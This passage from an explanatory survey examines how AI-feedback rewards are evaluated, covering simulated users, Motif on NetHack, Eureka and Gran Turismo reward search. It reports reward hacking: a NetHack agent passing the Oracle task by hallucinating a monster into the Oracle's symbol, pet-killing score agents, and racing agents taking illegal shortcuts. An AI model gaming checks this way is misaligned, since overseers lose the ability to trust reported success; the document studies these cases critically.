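where n is the number of ratings, m is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With 100 ratings of the correctly trained agents, ten from each user, and a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 18 independent ratings. A test that treated all 200 as independent would overstate the evidence. The conclusion may well survive a proper test, because the gap is large, but the ten users' separate averages would be needed to check.

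A simpler approach, the two-sided sign test, counts users instead of ratings. Suppose all ten users preferred the agent trained on their own labels. If the labels made no difference, each user would be equally likely to prefer either agent, and the chance that all ten would agree, in either direction, would be 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. Luck would therefore be a poor explanation for that result.

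But a developer would also want to know what share of all users the method would serve. If the true share were 69 percent, ten successes out of ten would still happen about 2.5 percent of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). By the usual convention, this makes 69 percent the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval. A perfect result from ten people is therefore compatible with a method that fails nearly a third of users. Raising the lower end to 95 percent would take 72 users without a failure. "Versatile", the style that motivated the work, had only two users, and if both were satisfied the lower end would be 16 percent. These figures also assume that the ten were a random sample of future users, and someone counts as served merely for preferring the right agent to its opposite.

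### What a pilot is for

A pilot study can reveal serious problems before researchers pay for a larger study. If a fault affects 30 percent of users, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of ten will run into it, but if it affects 5 percent, the chance is only 40 percent. The ten users in this study could have exposed a method that often ignored people's examples, but they could easily have missed one that failed a small minority.

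The pilot also showed how people describe what they want. Roughly half of the users didn't choose from the researchers' list and instead asked for something like "considerate" or "ambitious". None of the four formulas covers those words, and more tests against the formulas would not have revealed this. A few attentive people can notice things that measurements miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did in 2025 when they felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off.

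There is a fair case for stopping at ten in early work. Each user required two newly trained agents, with GPT-3 judging throughout. In the main experiments an agent trained on 250 negotiation set-ups, so at the same settings the study would have needed some 5,000 judged negotiations. The effect was also large enough for a small sample to detect. A common rule for the number of users is

n ≈ (2.8 × s / d)²

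where d is the average gap between the two agents' ratings and s is how much that gap varies from user to user. The 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. If s is 1.2, a gap of 2.16 points requires about five users, once a correction for very small samples is added. Kwon and colleagues wanted to know whether the method worked at all, called their study a pilot, and said they planned a larger one.

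That larger study would need harder comparisons, which require many more users. If the right agent beat a neutral one by half a point, the same rule would call for about 45 users. The researchers should choose the statistical test in advance and treat each user as one unit. Users should not know which agent is which, and they should label a fresh set of negotiations so that the researchers can check both the judge and the formula against those labels. Having users label some negotiations twice would also help, because no judge can agree with a person more reliably than that person agrees with themselves. Since an agent can fit the word "stubborn" and still lose the deal, users should also say which agent they would send to negotiate for them.

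The choice of participants also matters. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 40 people for most of their groups and had them use a shop's AI agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A study of ten people would be very unlikely to detect a difference of that size. Kwon and colleagues' method may have a similar gap between groups, since it depends on a language model understanding explanations in the user's own words.

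### Simulated users in place of people

Having a language model play the users would avoid the slow work of recruiting people. The model would have to behave as users do and rate agents as they would, and the evidence on both is mixed.

Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, tested whether language models can predict people's behaviour. They had records from four studies of apps that helped people quit smoking or improve their mental well-being, with between 1,710 and 5,199 observations in each. They described a user to a model, for example someone who is confident but does not think preparing to quit is important, and said the user had just received feedback from a human coach. The model then predicted how much effort the user would put into the next activity and how their state of mind would change. The researchers tested five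 openly available models this way and had human raters make the same predictions.

They then used the models' predictions to train policies for choosing what an app should do, and tested these on simulated users built from the real records. Every policy beat the weakest baseline, which was a random policy or the worst possible one. Only one matched the best policy learned from real data, in a study with just two actions. The best models predicted people's responses about as well as the human raters did. But with between 40 and 200 real observations per action, real data beat every model and the raters. Generating more than about 200 predictions per action brought little improvement. The comparison somewhat favored the real data, because the researchers drew these observations from the same records they used as the right answer.

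Matching the raters is easier than it may seem, because they were guessing how a stranger would react from a few lines of description, and in one of the four studies they did worse than a simple average. A researcher who defines "versatile" on a user's behalf is making a similar guess. The result suggests that a model can make this kind of guess about as well as a person can, which is useful when no data exist, but the guess does not replace asking the user.

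In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. Each shopper named a product they had bought on Amazon, then talked to an AI assistant that had to work out which of 15 similar products it was. The study tested three assistants, each with a pool of 25 shoppers. For every product, the researchers also built a simulated shopper that knew the right answer and revealed it gradually. The table shows how often each assistant ranked the right product first. The figures for the smallest assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, are calculated from the averages and the other two rows.

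| Assistant | Real shoppers | Simulated shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 29% | about 42% |
| Average | 40.9% | 42.0% |

GPT-5.4 did better with real shoppers than with simulated ones, while both Qwen models did better with simulated shoppers. The averages for real and simulated shoppers are close largely because these differences cancel out, but Dai and colleagues conclude from them that the two groups are comparable. A company choosing an assistant by simulation would have ranked GPT-5.4 last, although it came first with real shoppers.

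The samples are too small to be sure of this. GPT-5.4's result with real shoppers has a standard error of 11 points, so a 13-point gap could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues also report a score that rewards ranking the right product highly and penalises long conversations. On that measure, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15 with people and 0.98 with simulated shoppers, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. In the simulators' favour, the researchers finished designing them before running the comparison, so they did not tune them to match the results with real shoppers.

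In the shop tasks, too, similar averages hid differences between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues picked tasks on which the agent succeeded with simulated users 50 percent of the time on average, almost the same as its 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English. But at each level of difficulty, the success rates with those speakers differed from the simulated ones by about 12 percentage points on average. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of American participants. Some of that gap would appear even with perfect simulators, because the agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance. Changing the model that played the user also shifted the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points across the full set of shop tasks.

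Simulated users also tend to be easier to deal with and please than people are. The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, it scored the agent as more human than they did, by 55 percent of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter about task success. If a similarly lenient model had rated the negotiation agents, it might still have preferred the right agent to its opposite, but an average rating of 3.72 would have meant very little.

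A more basic difficulty is that preferences that are hard to specify are also hard to simulate. Dai and colleagues could build simulated shoppers because each real shopper had named a product, and they acknowledge that they could not validate their simulators for people who had only a vague idea of what they wanted. To simulate a new hire, a researcher would have to tell the model what the new hire means by "versatile". If the researcher writes the definition, the simulated user will judge agents by the researcher's interpretation, much as the formula did. If the model supplies it, the simulated user and the AI judge may agree because they share the same misunderstanding.

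Simulated users are still useful before a study with real participants for finding faults in the procedure, such as a prompt that breaks when an explanation is very short. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons between agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

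## NetHack, where the game's score is a poor measure of good play

NetHack's built-in score provides a ground-truth reward, whereas the researchers had to write their own for the negotiation tasks. In this 1987 game, drawn in text characters, the player explores a dungeon level by level, fights monsters, gathers equipment and tries to recover an amulet from the lowest level. Each game has a newly generated dungeon, and death ends the game for good. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that people often take years to win for the first time, even with outside guides.

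### What the score rewards

The score rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a new level, and it can separate disastrous play from competent play. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes two games played by Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. In the earlier game, the model dug down to dungeon level 11 with a beginner's character and died with 576 points. Prayer can heal a dying character, and by the later game the model had learned to pray only when it was safe. It reached 25,822 points in that game.

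NetHack players want different things from the game. Some experienced players try to win without killing a single monster, and others try to win with as low a score as possible. Both do worse on score than someone who wins after killing every monster they meet.

The score also rewards behaviour that most players would avoid. Every character starts with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog, which helps in fights. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the player to kill for points. In *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4 percent of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether AI feedback would produce better play.

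### From game messages to a reward

Their method, Motif, has three phases. It starts from the short messages that NetHack shows on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers collected messages from games played by agents being trained on the score, and formed 500,000 pairs. The AI judge, Meta's open model Llama 2 70B, received two messages at a time and nothing else from the screen. The researchers prompted it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and choose the one more likely to mean progress, or neither. They also told it to favour agents that "maximize the score in the game", with kills, gold and descending the stairs as examples.

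In the second phase, the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They treated "neither" as half a vote for each message, which gives the penalty

−½ log P(a preferred to b) − ½ log P(b preferred to a)

The loss for a "neither" answer is smallest, at 0.69, when the two messages have equal scores, and rises to 0.81 when the scores differ by one. Training on a "neither" therefore moves the two scores closer together. Zhao and colleagues instead discarded such answers from their traffic judge.

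In the third phase, an agent plays the game and trains on the reward model's scores, either alone or added to the game's own reward. The researchers first adjusted the scores:

reward = s / N³ if s ≥ ε, and otherwise 0

Here s is the message's score, N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and ε is a threshold set at the median score. The threshold removes noise from the judge's choices between dull or unhelpful messages, but it also leaves bad events unpunished. Messages about kicking the kitten were among the lowest-scoring, yet the agent received zero reward for them rather than a penalty, the same as for any other message below the threshold.

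Dividing by N³ keeps the agent from gaining much by triggering the same message repeatedly. A message earns an eighth of its first reward the second time and a twenty-seventh the third, so even endless repetition yields a total of only about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this scaling, the agent got stuck in loops. The judge rated messages about weapons and armour highly, but the agent had no commands for using them, so it kept pursuing actions it could not perform.

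### Beating the score on its own measure

The agent trained only on AI feedback ended with a higher game score than the agent trained on the score itself. Adding the two rewards together raised the score further. Klissarov and colleagues averaged ten training runs but show the scores only as learning curves, without final values. They give only a rough comparison, saying that Motif sometimes performed twice as well as the agents that had supplied the messages.

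It may seem impossible for a proxy to beat the ground-truth reward at its own game. If J(π) is the average score of a policy π, and π* is the best possible policy, then the result was

J(trained on the score) < J(trained on AI feedback) ≤ J(π*)

So training on the score had not found the highest-scoring policy. The score exactly measured what the researchers were counting, but it was hard to learn from.

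One reason is that going downstairs earns points at once, while the points from careful play come much later. The score-trained agent learned to rush down, where it met monsters too strong for it. With a discount factor of 0.999, for example, 100 points that arrive 3,000 steps later count for only about 5 now, less than 20 points for taking the stairs immediately. The agent must also work out which of those 3,000 steps earned the later points.

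The AI-supplied reward came earlier and more often than points in the game. Opening a door earns no points, but Llama 2 had learned from text that doors lead to new places, so "The door opens." was among the messages it preferred most. Klissarov and colleagues call such rewards anticipatory and compare them to a value function, which estimates the future reward a situation will lead to. An agent with even a rough estimate of this kind doesn't have to discover for itself that doors are useful.

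Motif also had some help from the score, because the judge's prompt named it as the goal and the messages came from agents trained on it for a billion steps. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, object that Motif is therefore "inapplicable in a truly reward-free setup". Two of the original Motif experiments weaken this objection. Agents still did well when the researchers removed the sentence about the score from the prompt, though the sentence helped considerably. Performance also dropped only slightly when they removed all pairs with a message from a game that had scored above 700.

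The result is good evidence that AI feedback can make a known objective easier to learn. It doesn't show that the feedback matches what players want, because the researchers measured success by the game's score. For example, a player trying to win without killing anything would get little help from a reward that favours messages like "You kill the newt!", even if it raised the score.

### Did the agent play as people do?

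Besides the score, Klissarov and colleagues compared agents on survival time, monsters killed, experience and gold gained, and dungeon depth. The agent trained only on AI feedback lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience than the agent trained on the score, which descended quickly. The agent trained on both rewards used its better fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the agent trained on AI feedback alone.

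They describe the agent trained only on AI feedback as "more aligned to a player's behavior", but they don't compare it with human games or report a study in which players judged the agents. They relied on their own sense of how people play, which is plausible, since most players would agree that rushing down with a weak character is a mistake. But they cite a public collection of recorded human games, and could have used it to test the claim by checking how long people stay on each level before going down.

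The clearest evidence is how often the agents killed their pets. The agent trained only on AI feedback did so 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.4 percent for the score-trained agent. Since the threshold removed any penalty for hurting the pet, the improvement probably came from taking away the incentive to kill it. The rate for the agent trained on AI feedback also varied by 25 percentage points either side of its average, so some training runs must have produced agents that killed their pets far more often than others. The researchers again assumed that people wouldn't normally kill their pet, though few players would dispute that.

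In an October 2023 post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, D'Oro wrote that the agents went deeper only when it was safe. One reader who knew the game replied that "safe" is relative in NetHack, because a character who stays on the first level will eventually starve. One of the paper's two lead authors agreed and softened the claim, saying that Motif perhaps played "a bit more safe given its abilities".

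### Misalignment by composition

The Oracle is a character in the game, unrelated to the oracle agents of earlier sections. It appears in every game, somewhere between levels five and nine. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for training NetHack agents, includes finding the Oracle as a task. The paper describes this task as difficult because an agent must go down several staircases and often search each level thoroughly. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches the Oracle.

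Agents trained only on this reward or only on AI feedback never found the Oracle. An agent trained on the sum of the two succeeded in about 30 percent of games. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched the successful games, they saw that the agent almost never went past the first level.

The task counts as done if the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's on the screen, with no other check. The agent learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees monsters as random other creatures, so the agent stood beside a monster without attacking until it looked like the Oracle.

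The same reader of D'Oro's post doubted that this could work so often. The game has about 385 kinds of monster, so a 30 percent chance of seeing the Oracle would take around 137 turns beside a monster (1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.30), and a weak character would rarely survive that long. The lead author looked again and found that pressing Enter changed the hallucination without any game time passing, so the agent could keep pressing it safely. The paper doesn't mention this trick and describes the agent as hoping to survive the encounter.

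Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon misalignment by composition. The agent behaved acceptably when trained on each reward alone but cheated when trained on their sum. The AI feedback taught the agent to stay alive and fight, which it needed for the trick, but gave it no reason to seek out the Oracle's symbol. The task reward gave it a strong reason. By the weights listed in the paper, finding the Oracle was worth 500, while a new message one standard deviation above average was worth 0.1.

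Calling the task reward "acceptable" is generous, though. An agent trained on it alone learned nothing, and D'Oro himself calls that agent incompetent. The reward was faulty from the start, but no agent had been capable enough to exploit the fault. On this reading, the AI feedback only made the agent competent, and any other source of competence might have had the same effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case among 26 anecdotes about AI systems, and concludes from such cases that large pretrained models have not solved reward hacking and can make it worse.

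The reward that failed here was the one the experiment treated as the truth. The 30 percent success rate was accurate by that reward, and only watching the games revealed the problem. The researchers then changed the check so that it no longer counted success while the agent was hallucinating. The agent with both rewards still found the Oracle, but less often. The lower rate is probably a fairer measure of what Motif can do, though the new check rules out only the one trick the researchers had seen.

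### Steering the agent, and rewording the prompt

Motif's users can change the objective by editing a sentence in the judge's prompt. The researchers trained three agents, each with a different instruction to the judge, and compared each with an agent whose judge had no instruction about what to prefer.

| Agent | Instruction to the judge | Gain on the matching measure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
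| Gold Collector | Prefer gold, never combat or descent | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Prefer descent, never combat or gold | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Monster Slayer | Prefer combat, never gold or descent | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

All three agents moved in the requested direction, and the change was large for gold and combat. But each instruction also prohibited something, and the researchers report only the measure that was meant to rise. A Gold Collector that doubled its gold by fighting, which its instruction prohibited, would still have counted as a success.

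The Monster Slayer also shows that an instruction can override a preference the user didn't think to mention. Messages about harming the pet scored very low under the default prompt, but "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most in the ranking under the combat prompt. The user would probably have wanted an exception for the dog.

A change to the prompt that few people would consider important determined whether the agent cheated on the Oracle task. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with nearly the same meaning, which used "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asked the judge to comment on its uncertainty. The agent trained with the first version learned to hallucinate, while the agent trained with the second went down through the dungeon to look for the Oracle. The two versions did about equally well on the score task, so the scores would not have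 revealed this difference. By comparison, replacing the word "stubborn" in Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task lowered labelling accuracy by only a few points. Klissarov and colleagues tested only two wordings, so we can't tell how common such reversals are.

With a combined reward, agents also reached the third level more often when the judge was Llama 2 70B than when it was the 7B or 13B version. Agents with the 70B judge succeeded far more consistently on the original Oracle task. They succeeded by hallucinating, so the larger judge presumably made them cheat more reliably.

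### What later work changed

Zheng and colleagues built ONI, a system that doesn't need messages collected in advance. The judge labels messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent plays, and the agent trains on the labels as they arrive. The best version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it did somewhat worse. It used a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks.

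They also found that the usual NetHack tasks require little understanding. One of their baselines, which has no AI judge, turns each word of a message and of a written goal into a list of numbers, adds up the lists for each text, and rewards messages whose totals resemble the goal's. With the same scaling for repeated messages, it matched Motif or came close. The difference appeared only when the researchers tested two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold. The goals share most of their words, and the baseline produced almost identical agents, while ONI produced agents that behaved differently, as requested. Opposite goals therefore test a judge's grasp of an objective much better than a high score does.

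Even when ONI's agents received no reward from the game, they still learned from a judge that was told to prefer agents that maximise the score and was given examples of messages labelled in advance. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses almost the same sentence about maximising the score.

In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) moved further from the score by describing five skills in words, including exploring, going down, and trading with shopkeepers, and training each on its own AI-supplied reward. A language model then wrote code to combine the skills for a new task. The game's messages gave the judge too little context for such specific preferences, so the researchers added the character's dungeon and experience levels and showed what had changed over the previous 100 steps. They also added recorded human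 games to the data the judge compared. The agents could carry out requests, such as reaching a particular place or dealing with a shopkeeper, that agents trained to maximise the score could not. The researchers still wrote the tasks and decided what counted as success.

By 2026, some researchers were also using human games for evaluation. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports agents that train on the game's score, but its main measure of human-like progress comes from BALROG, a set of tests for game-playing models. BALROG's designers derived that measure from records of people playing NetHack, so it reflects how far real players get. It would still rate a player who set themselves the rule of winning without killing anything by how far they got, not by whether they kept to that rule.

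## Racing agents trained without a measure of success

NetHack at least came with a score. Eureka, the reward-writing system introduced earlier, needs a fitness metric to choose between its reward programs.

### Eureka and its fitness metric

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs, 16 per round. Each task had five searches of five rounds each, for up to 400 programs. The resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent.

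Formally, the search looks for

R* = argmax F(A(R))

where R is a reward program, A(R) is the agent that training on it produces, and F is the fitness metric. F came with the tasks. For a robot arm opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a fixed point and 0 otherwise. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, F is the distance it gains at each step.

The cabinet metric is easy to write, but an untrained arm almost never opens the door, so the metric gives it little to learn from. Eureka's programs add rewards for partial progress, such as bringing two robotic hands close to a block they have to push. As with Motif and NetHack's score, this makes a known objective easier to learn. But the method assumes that someone has already done the hard part, which is writing F. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and give "running in a stable gait" as an example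 of a behaviour that is hard to specify mathematically.

For such cases, the researchers tried replacing the metric with a person. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time, and the person commented on the resulting humanoid. The first agent moved in forward squat jumps, so the person asked for running. The next alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, which the person called a duck walk. The third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward left out an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back. The researchers kept the comments colloquial so that the method wouldn't require expertise, but the person had to know what was in the code to notice the missing penalty.

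They then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research videos of this agent and the best agent from the ordinary search, in random order. A large majority preferred the agent trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. With 20 viewers, 15 votes for one agent are unlikely to be luck, since a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time if people had no preference.

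The researcher's fitness metric ranks these two agents in the opposite order from the viewers because it counts only forward progress. This evidence is narrow, since it concerns one pair of videos. The viewers also weren't the ones who had asked for the running, so their votes show that the gait appealed to other people, not that the person who asked got what they wanted.

### A racing game with the metric removed

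In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to choose between agents and had a person comment only on the winner. In a search over hundreds of rewards, commenting on every agent would take far too much of that person's time. The researchers, mostly at Sony AI, worked with Gran Turismo 7, a realistic car-racing game. Sony already had GT Sophy, an agent for the series that had beaten top human players, and experts had refined its reward over a long period.

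The new system started from a single sentence asking for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The researchers kept it vague to avoid building in their own ideas about a good reward. It is easy to check who won a race, but sportsmanship is as hard to put into a formula as "versatile" bargaining.

Each run of the system had four rounds, and each round had five steps:

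1. GPT-4o reads the goal and an annotated list of the data the game provides, then writes ten reward programs. Each program is a weighted sum of several parts, and GPT-4o also chooses the weights.
2. A filter keeps the five programs that agree best with the AI judge's earlier choices, although the runs produced too few choices for this to help much.
3. A learning algorithm trains one agent on each of the five programs, for a fifth of the usual training length.
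4. The AI judge, GPT-4.1, compares all ten possible pairs of agents, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking.
5. One of the authors watches the top agent and writes comments. These go back to GPT-4o with the agent's reward code and training record.

After the last round, the researchers trained new agents at full length with the winning reward. The searches took a lot of computing time. A full-length training run for GT Sophy takes about ten days on a high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and the 20 shortened runs in one search add up to four full-length runs.

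A four-lap race takes 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge gets only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. An agent that drove cleanly at first and shoved its rivals aside on the last lap would therefore pass as sportsmanlike. The system cuts the footage into 15-second clips at ten frames per second and adds game data for each frame. GPT-4.1 describes and compares the two agents in each clip, then a language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent, with no option to call a tie.

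### Ten runs with and without a human

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues ran three versions of the system ten times each. The first was the full system. In the second, GPT-4o wrote only one reward per round, so the filter and the judge had nothing to choose between, but the author still commented. The third kept the filter and the judge but replaced the author's comments with a language model's. An agent counted as valid if it stayed within set limits for collisions and time off the track.

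| | Full system | One reward per round | AI comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid final agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The human expert had played the series for over 25 years and regularly ranked in the top 5 percent of players. Every version of the system produced at least one agent that placed better than GT Sophy, although the search began with only one sentence. Without a human, the system could still find an excellent reward, but most of its runs ended with an agent that broke the limits.

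The author's comments made a clear difference. The full system produced valid agents in all 10 runs, while the version with AI comments did so in 3 of 10. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would arise by luck only about 0.3 percent of the time. The AI judge's contribution is much less certain. The researchers point out that if the judge guessed at random, the system would amount to writing one reward per round. The version with one reward per round therefore shows roughly what the system achieves without a useful judge, and it produced valid agents in 8 of 10 runs. If it were as reliable as the full system, a gap at least this large would arise by luck nearly half the time.

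They also report that the full system performed more consistently and reached a higher ceiling than the version with one reward per round, so the judge may well have helped. But on this evidence, the system was more reliable with only a human than with only an AI judge.

### A formula for sportsmanship

The search used no fitness metric, but the evaluation did. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues note that human experts usually judge whether a production-level agent drives fairly. To compare many agents systematically, they measured two things instead: C, the time an agent spent touching other cars, and O, the time it spent off the track. Each agent started last against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI, and its result was

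result = finishing place if C ≤ C_max and O ≤ O_max, and last place otherwise

The researchers set the two limits by training five GT Sophy agents and taking the highest value of each measure among them, so all five passed by construction. This is better than inventing a number, since the limits reflect how much contact and corner-cutting remained after experts had spent years on GT Sophy's reward. But "10 of 10 valid" means only that the agents were about as clean as GT Sophy on two measures. It doesn't establish whether someone who asked for good sportsmanship would be satisfied.

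Contact time does not measure blame or force. An agent accumulates contact time when a rival hits it from behind, but very little when it spins a rival out with a quick tap. Blocking and weaving add none if the cars never touch. GT Sophy's own reward distinguishes collisions better, because one of its penalties uses an estimate of who caused a collision and grows with the square of the difference in the cars' velocities.

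The researchers included time off the track because they had noticed some agents gaining an advantage through illegal shortcuts. As with NetHack's Oracle task, people had to watch the agents to find out what the check missed. The researchers also ran 100 races per agent and kept only those in the middle half of the range of performance. This reduces the influence of unusual races, but if an agent drove recklessly in one race out of ten, this step might have removed those races.

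The evaluation partly overlaps with the rewards it was checking. All 200 reward programs that the researchers analysed discouraged collisions and penalised leaving the track. GPT-4o and the researchers evidently interpreted "sportsmanship" in much the same way. The evaluation confirms that the agents learned this interpretation, but it cannot detect aspects of sportsmanship that both GPT-4o and the researchers left out.

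### Ten people who knew the game

A separate test compared the AI judge with people. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues picked ten rounds at random from the full system's runs. Each round had five partly trained agents, which gave 100 pairs. Ten people familiar with Gran Turismo 7 read the same one-sentence goal, watched videos of 20 to 30 pairs each, and chose the better agent of each pair without knowing the judge's choice. At least two people rated every pair.

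| Who agreed with the human raters | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Other human raters | 78.5% |
| AI judge with video and game data | 74.1% |
| AI judge with game data only | 71.5% |
| AI judge with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The judge came close to the rate at which people agreed with each other, and with only 100 pairs, a four-point difference could easily be noise.

The researchers describe the 78.5 percent as an upper bound for the judge, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose each person picks the majority's favourite with probability q, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

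q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.785 when q is about 0.88. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with individual people 88 percent of the time. On the same assumption, the actual judge picked that favourite about 82 percent of the time, and the judge with only video about 67 percent. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that there was more room for improvement than the table implies.

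People judged from video alone, while the AI judge relied heavily on data from the game. The drop to 63 percent matters for other uses of the method because a camera pointed at a real robot or road does not supply the exact positions and speeds that a simulator can. The size of the drop may be out of date, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and newer models may be better at interpreting video.

This test comes closer than anything else in the paper to measuring what people wanted, because the raters applied their own idea of sportsmanship. But it covered partly trained agents, and the paper doesn't report a similar test of the final ones or how often the raters agreed with the formula based on C and O. Since the game records contact and time off the track, the researchers could have checked whether people preferred the agent the formula ranked higher. This check would have made the main results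 much more convincing if agreement was high, or cast doubt on the "valid" label if it was low.

### What the author's comments added

The AI judge only compared agents, so its answers could not show whether the best of five drove well. The author could write that the best agent was still driving too aggressively, and GPT-4o could then change the reward. This probably explains much of why the version with the author's comments had 10 valid runs and the version with AI comments had 3. The researchers think the AI version did worse mainly because its agents exceeded the limits on collisions and time off the track.

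A language model could in principle have made the same criticism, but the one writing the AI comments was instructed to summarise objectively and give no opinion on whether any behaviour was good or bad. GPT-4o therefore received a description of what the agent had done, but no judgement of whether any of it was a problem. The result of 3 in 10 shows that a neutral description is a poor substitute for a person's criticism, but not how well an AI model would do if it were allowed to criticise.

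The comments may have mattered most for the balance between winning and driving fairly. Nearly all the generated rewards contained similar parts, and the researchers could make most of them match the best one almost perfectly by adjusting only the weights. So the rewards differed mainly in how much each part counted. Suppose a reward gives 10 points for overtaking a car and takes away 5 for a collision. An agent that hits a car while forcing its way past then gains 5 points. If the collision penalty is 50 points, the same move loses 40. The phrase "good sportsmanship" doesn't determine which penalty is right, just as "marginally" didn't settle the trade-off for the traffic lights, but a person watching a race can say that the agent is taking too many risks.

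Small differences in the balance of reward weights can still matter after the weights are adjusted to match the best reward. The researchers made this adjustment for two runs with poor results and retrained the agents. In one run, the agent finished higher than before but had more collisions, even though its reward was now almost perfectly correlated with the best one.

A researcher on the project wrote one comment per round, and the comment after the fourth round came too late to affect a reward, so three comments shaped each run. That is far less work than labelling hundreds of pairs. But the researcher knew the game and reinforcement learning, and may have known that collisions and shortcuts would decide the result. An ordinary player might have written vaguer comments or cared about different things. Because all the comments came from one person, the experiment also doesn't show whether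 the system would produce noticeably different agents for two people with different ideas of fair racing.

### Driving in reverse, and drifting

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also asked for two behaviours that nobody had previously trained in the game with reinforcement learning. One agent had to race in reverse as fast as possible, and the other had to race normally but drift as much as possible. Both otherwise had to obey the usual rules. The researchers had no expert-designed agent to supply limits and used no formula to score the results.

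They ran the system once for each behaviour and report that, "based on human evaluations", one run was enough. They do not say how many people took part or what those people had to decide, and they add that they cannot comment on whether the behaviour was optimal. They published videos, which are a good test of whether the car is going backwards but a weak test of whether it is doing so as fast as it could, or whether the drifting agent gave up the right amount of speed for style.

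Of the agents in the paper, these two come closest to being trained without any ground truth, but the paper has the least evidence for them. Both behaviours would also be fairly easy to measure. A program could read the direction of travel from the game's data and measure drifting by the angle between where the car points and where it is heading. Sportsmanship is harder to define than either behaviour, but the researchers resorted to a formula for it.

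### Other searches without a given metric

A language model can also replace the fitness metric with one it writes. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) gave GPT-4.1 nano a description of a robot and its task. The model proposed a way to measure success and wrote code for it. They repeated this to get three independent evaluators. Each evaluator ranked the agents trained with eight candidate rewards, and a majority vote picked the winner, which the model then tried to improve.

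Cardenoso and Caarls used five of Eureka's tasks, including the running humanoid, and checked the final agents with metrics they wrote themselves. The best of their ten searches did about as well as the best of ten with Eureka, or better, although Eureka had used those same metrics throughout its search. This is good evidence that a model can work out a suitable metric when the task has an obvious one. On average, however, both methods did worse than the simulator's standard reward on every task, so Cardenoso and Caarls recommend running several searches and keeping the best. They used their own metrics to identify the best, but a user without a metric would still have the original problem of how to judge the agents.

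In *VIRAL*, Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues (2025) made the measure of success optional and asked people about the results. Users can describe a goal in words, draw it on an image, or do both. In one example, a spacecraft has to land along a path drawn in red. A success measure might register only that the craft had landed, not whether it followed the path. The system can improve its rewards with comments from a user or from a model that watches video.

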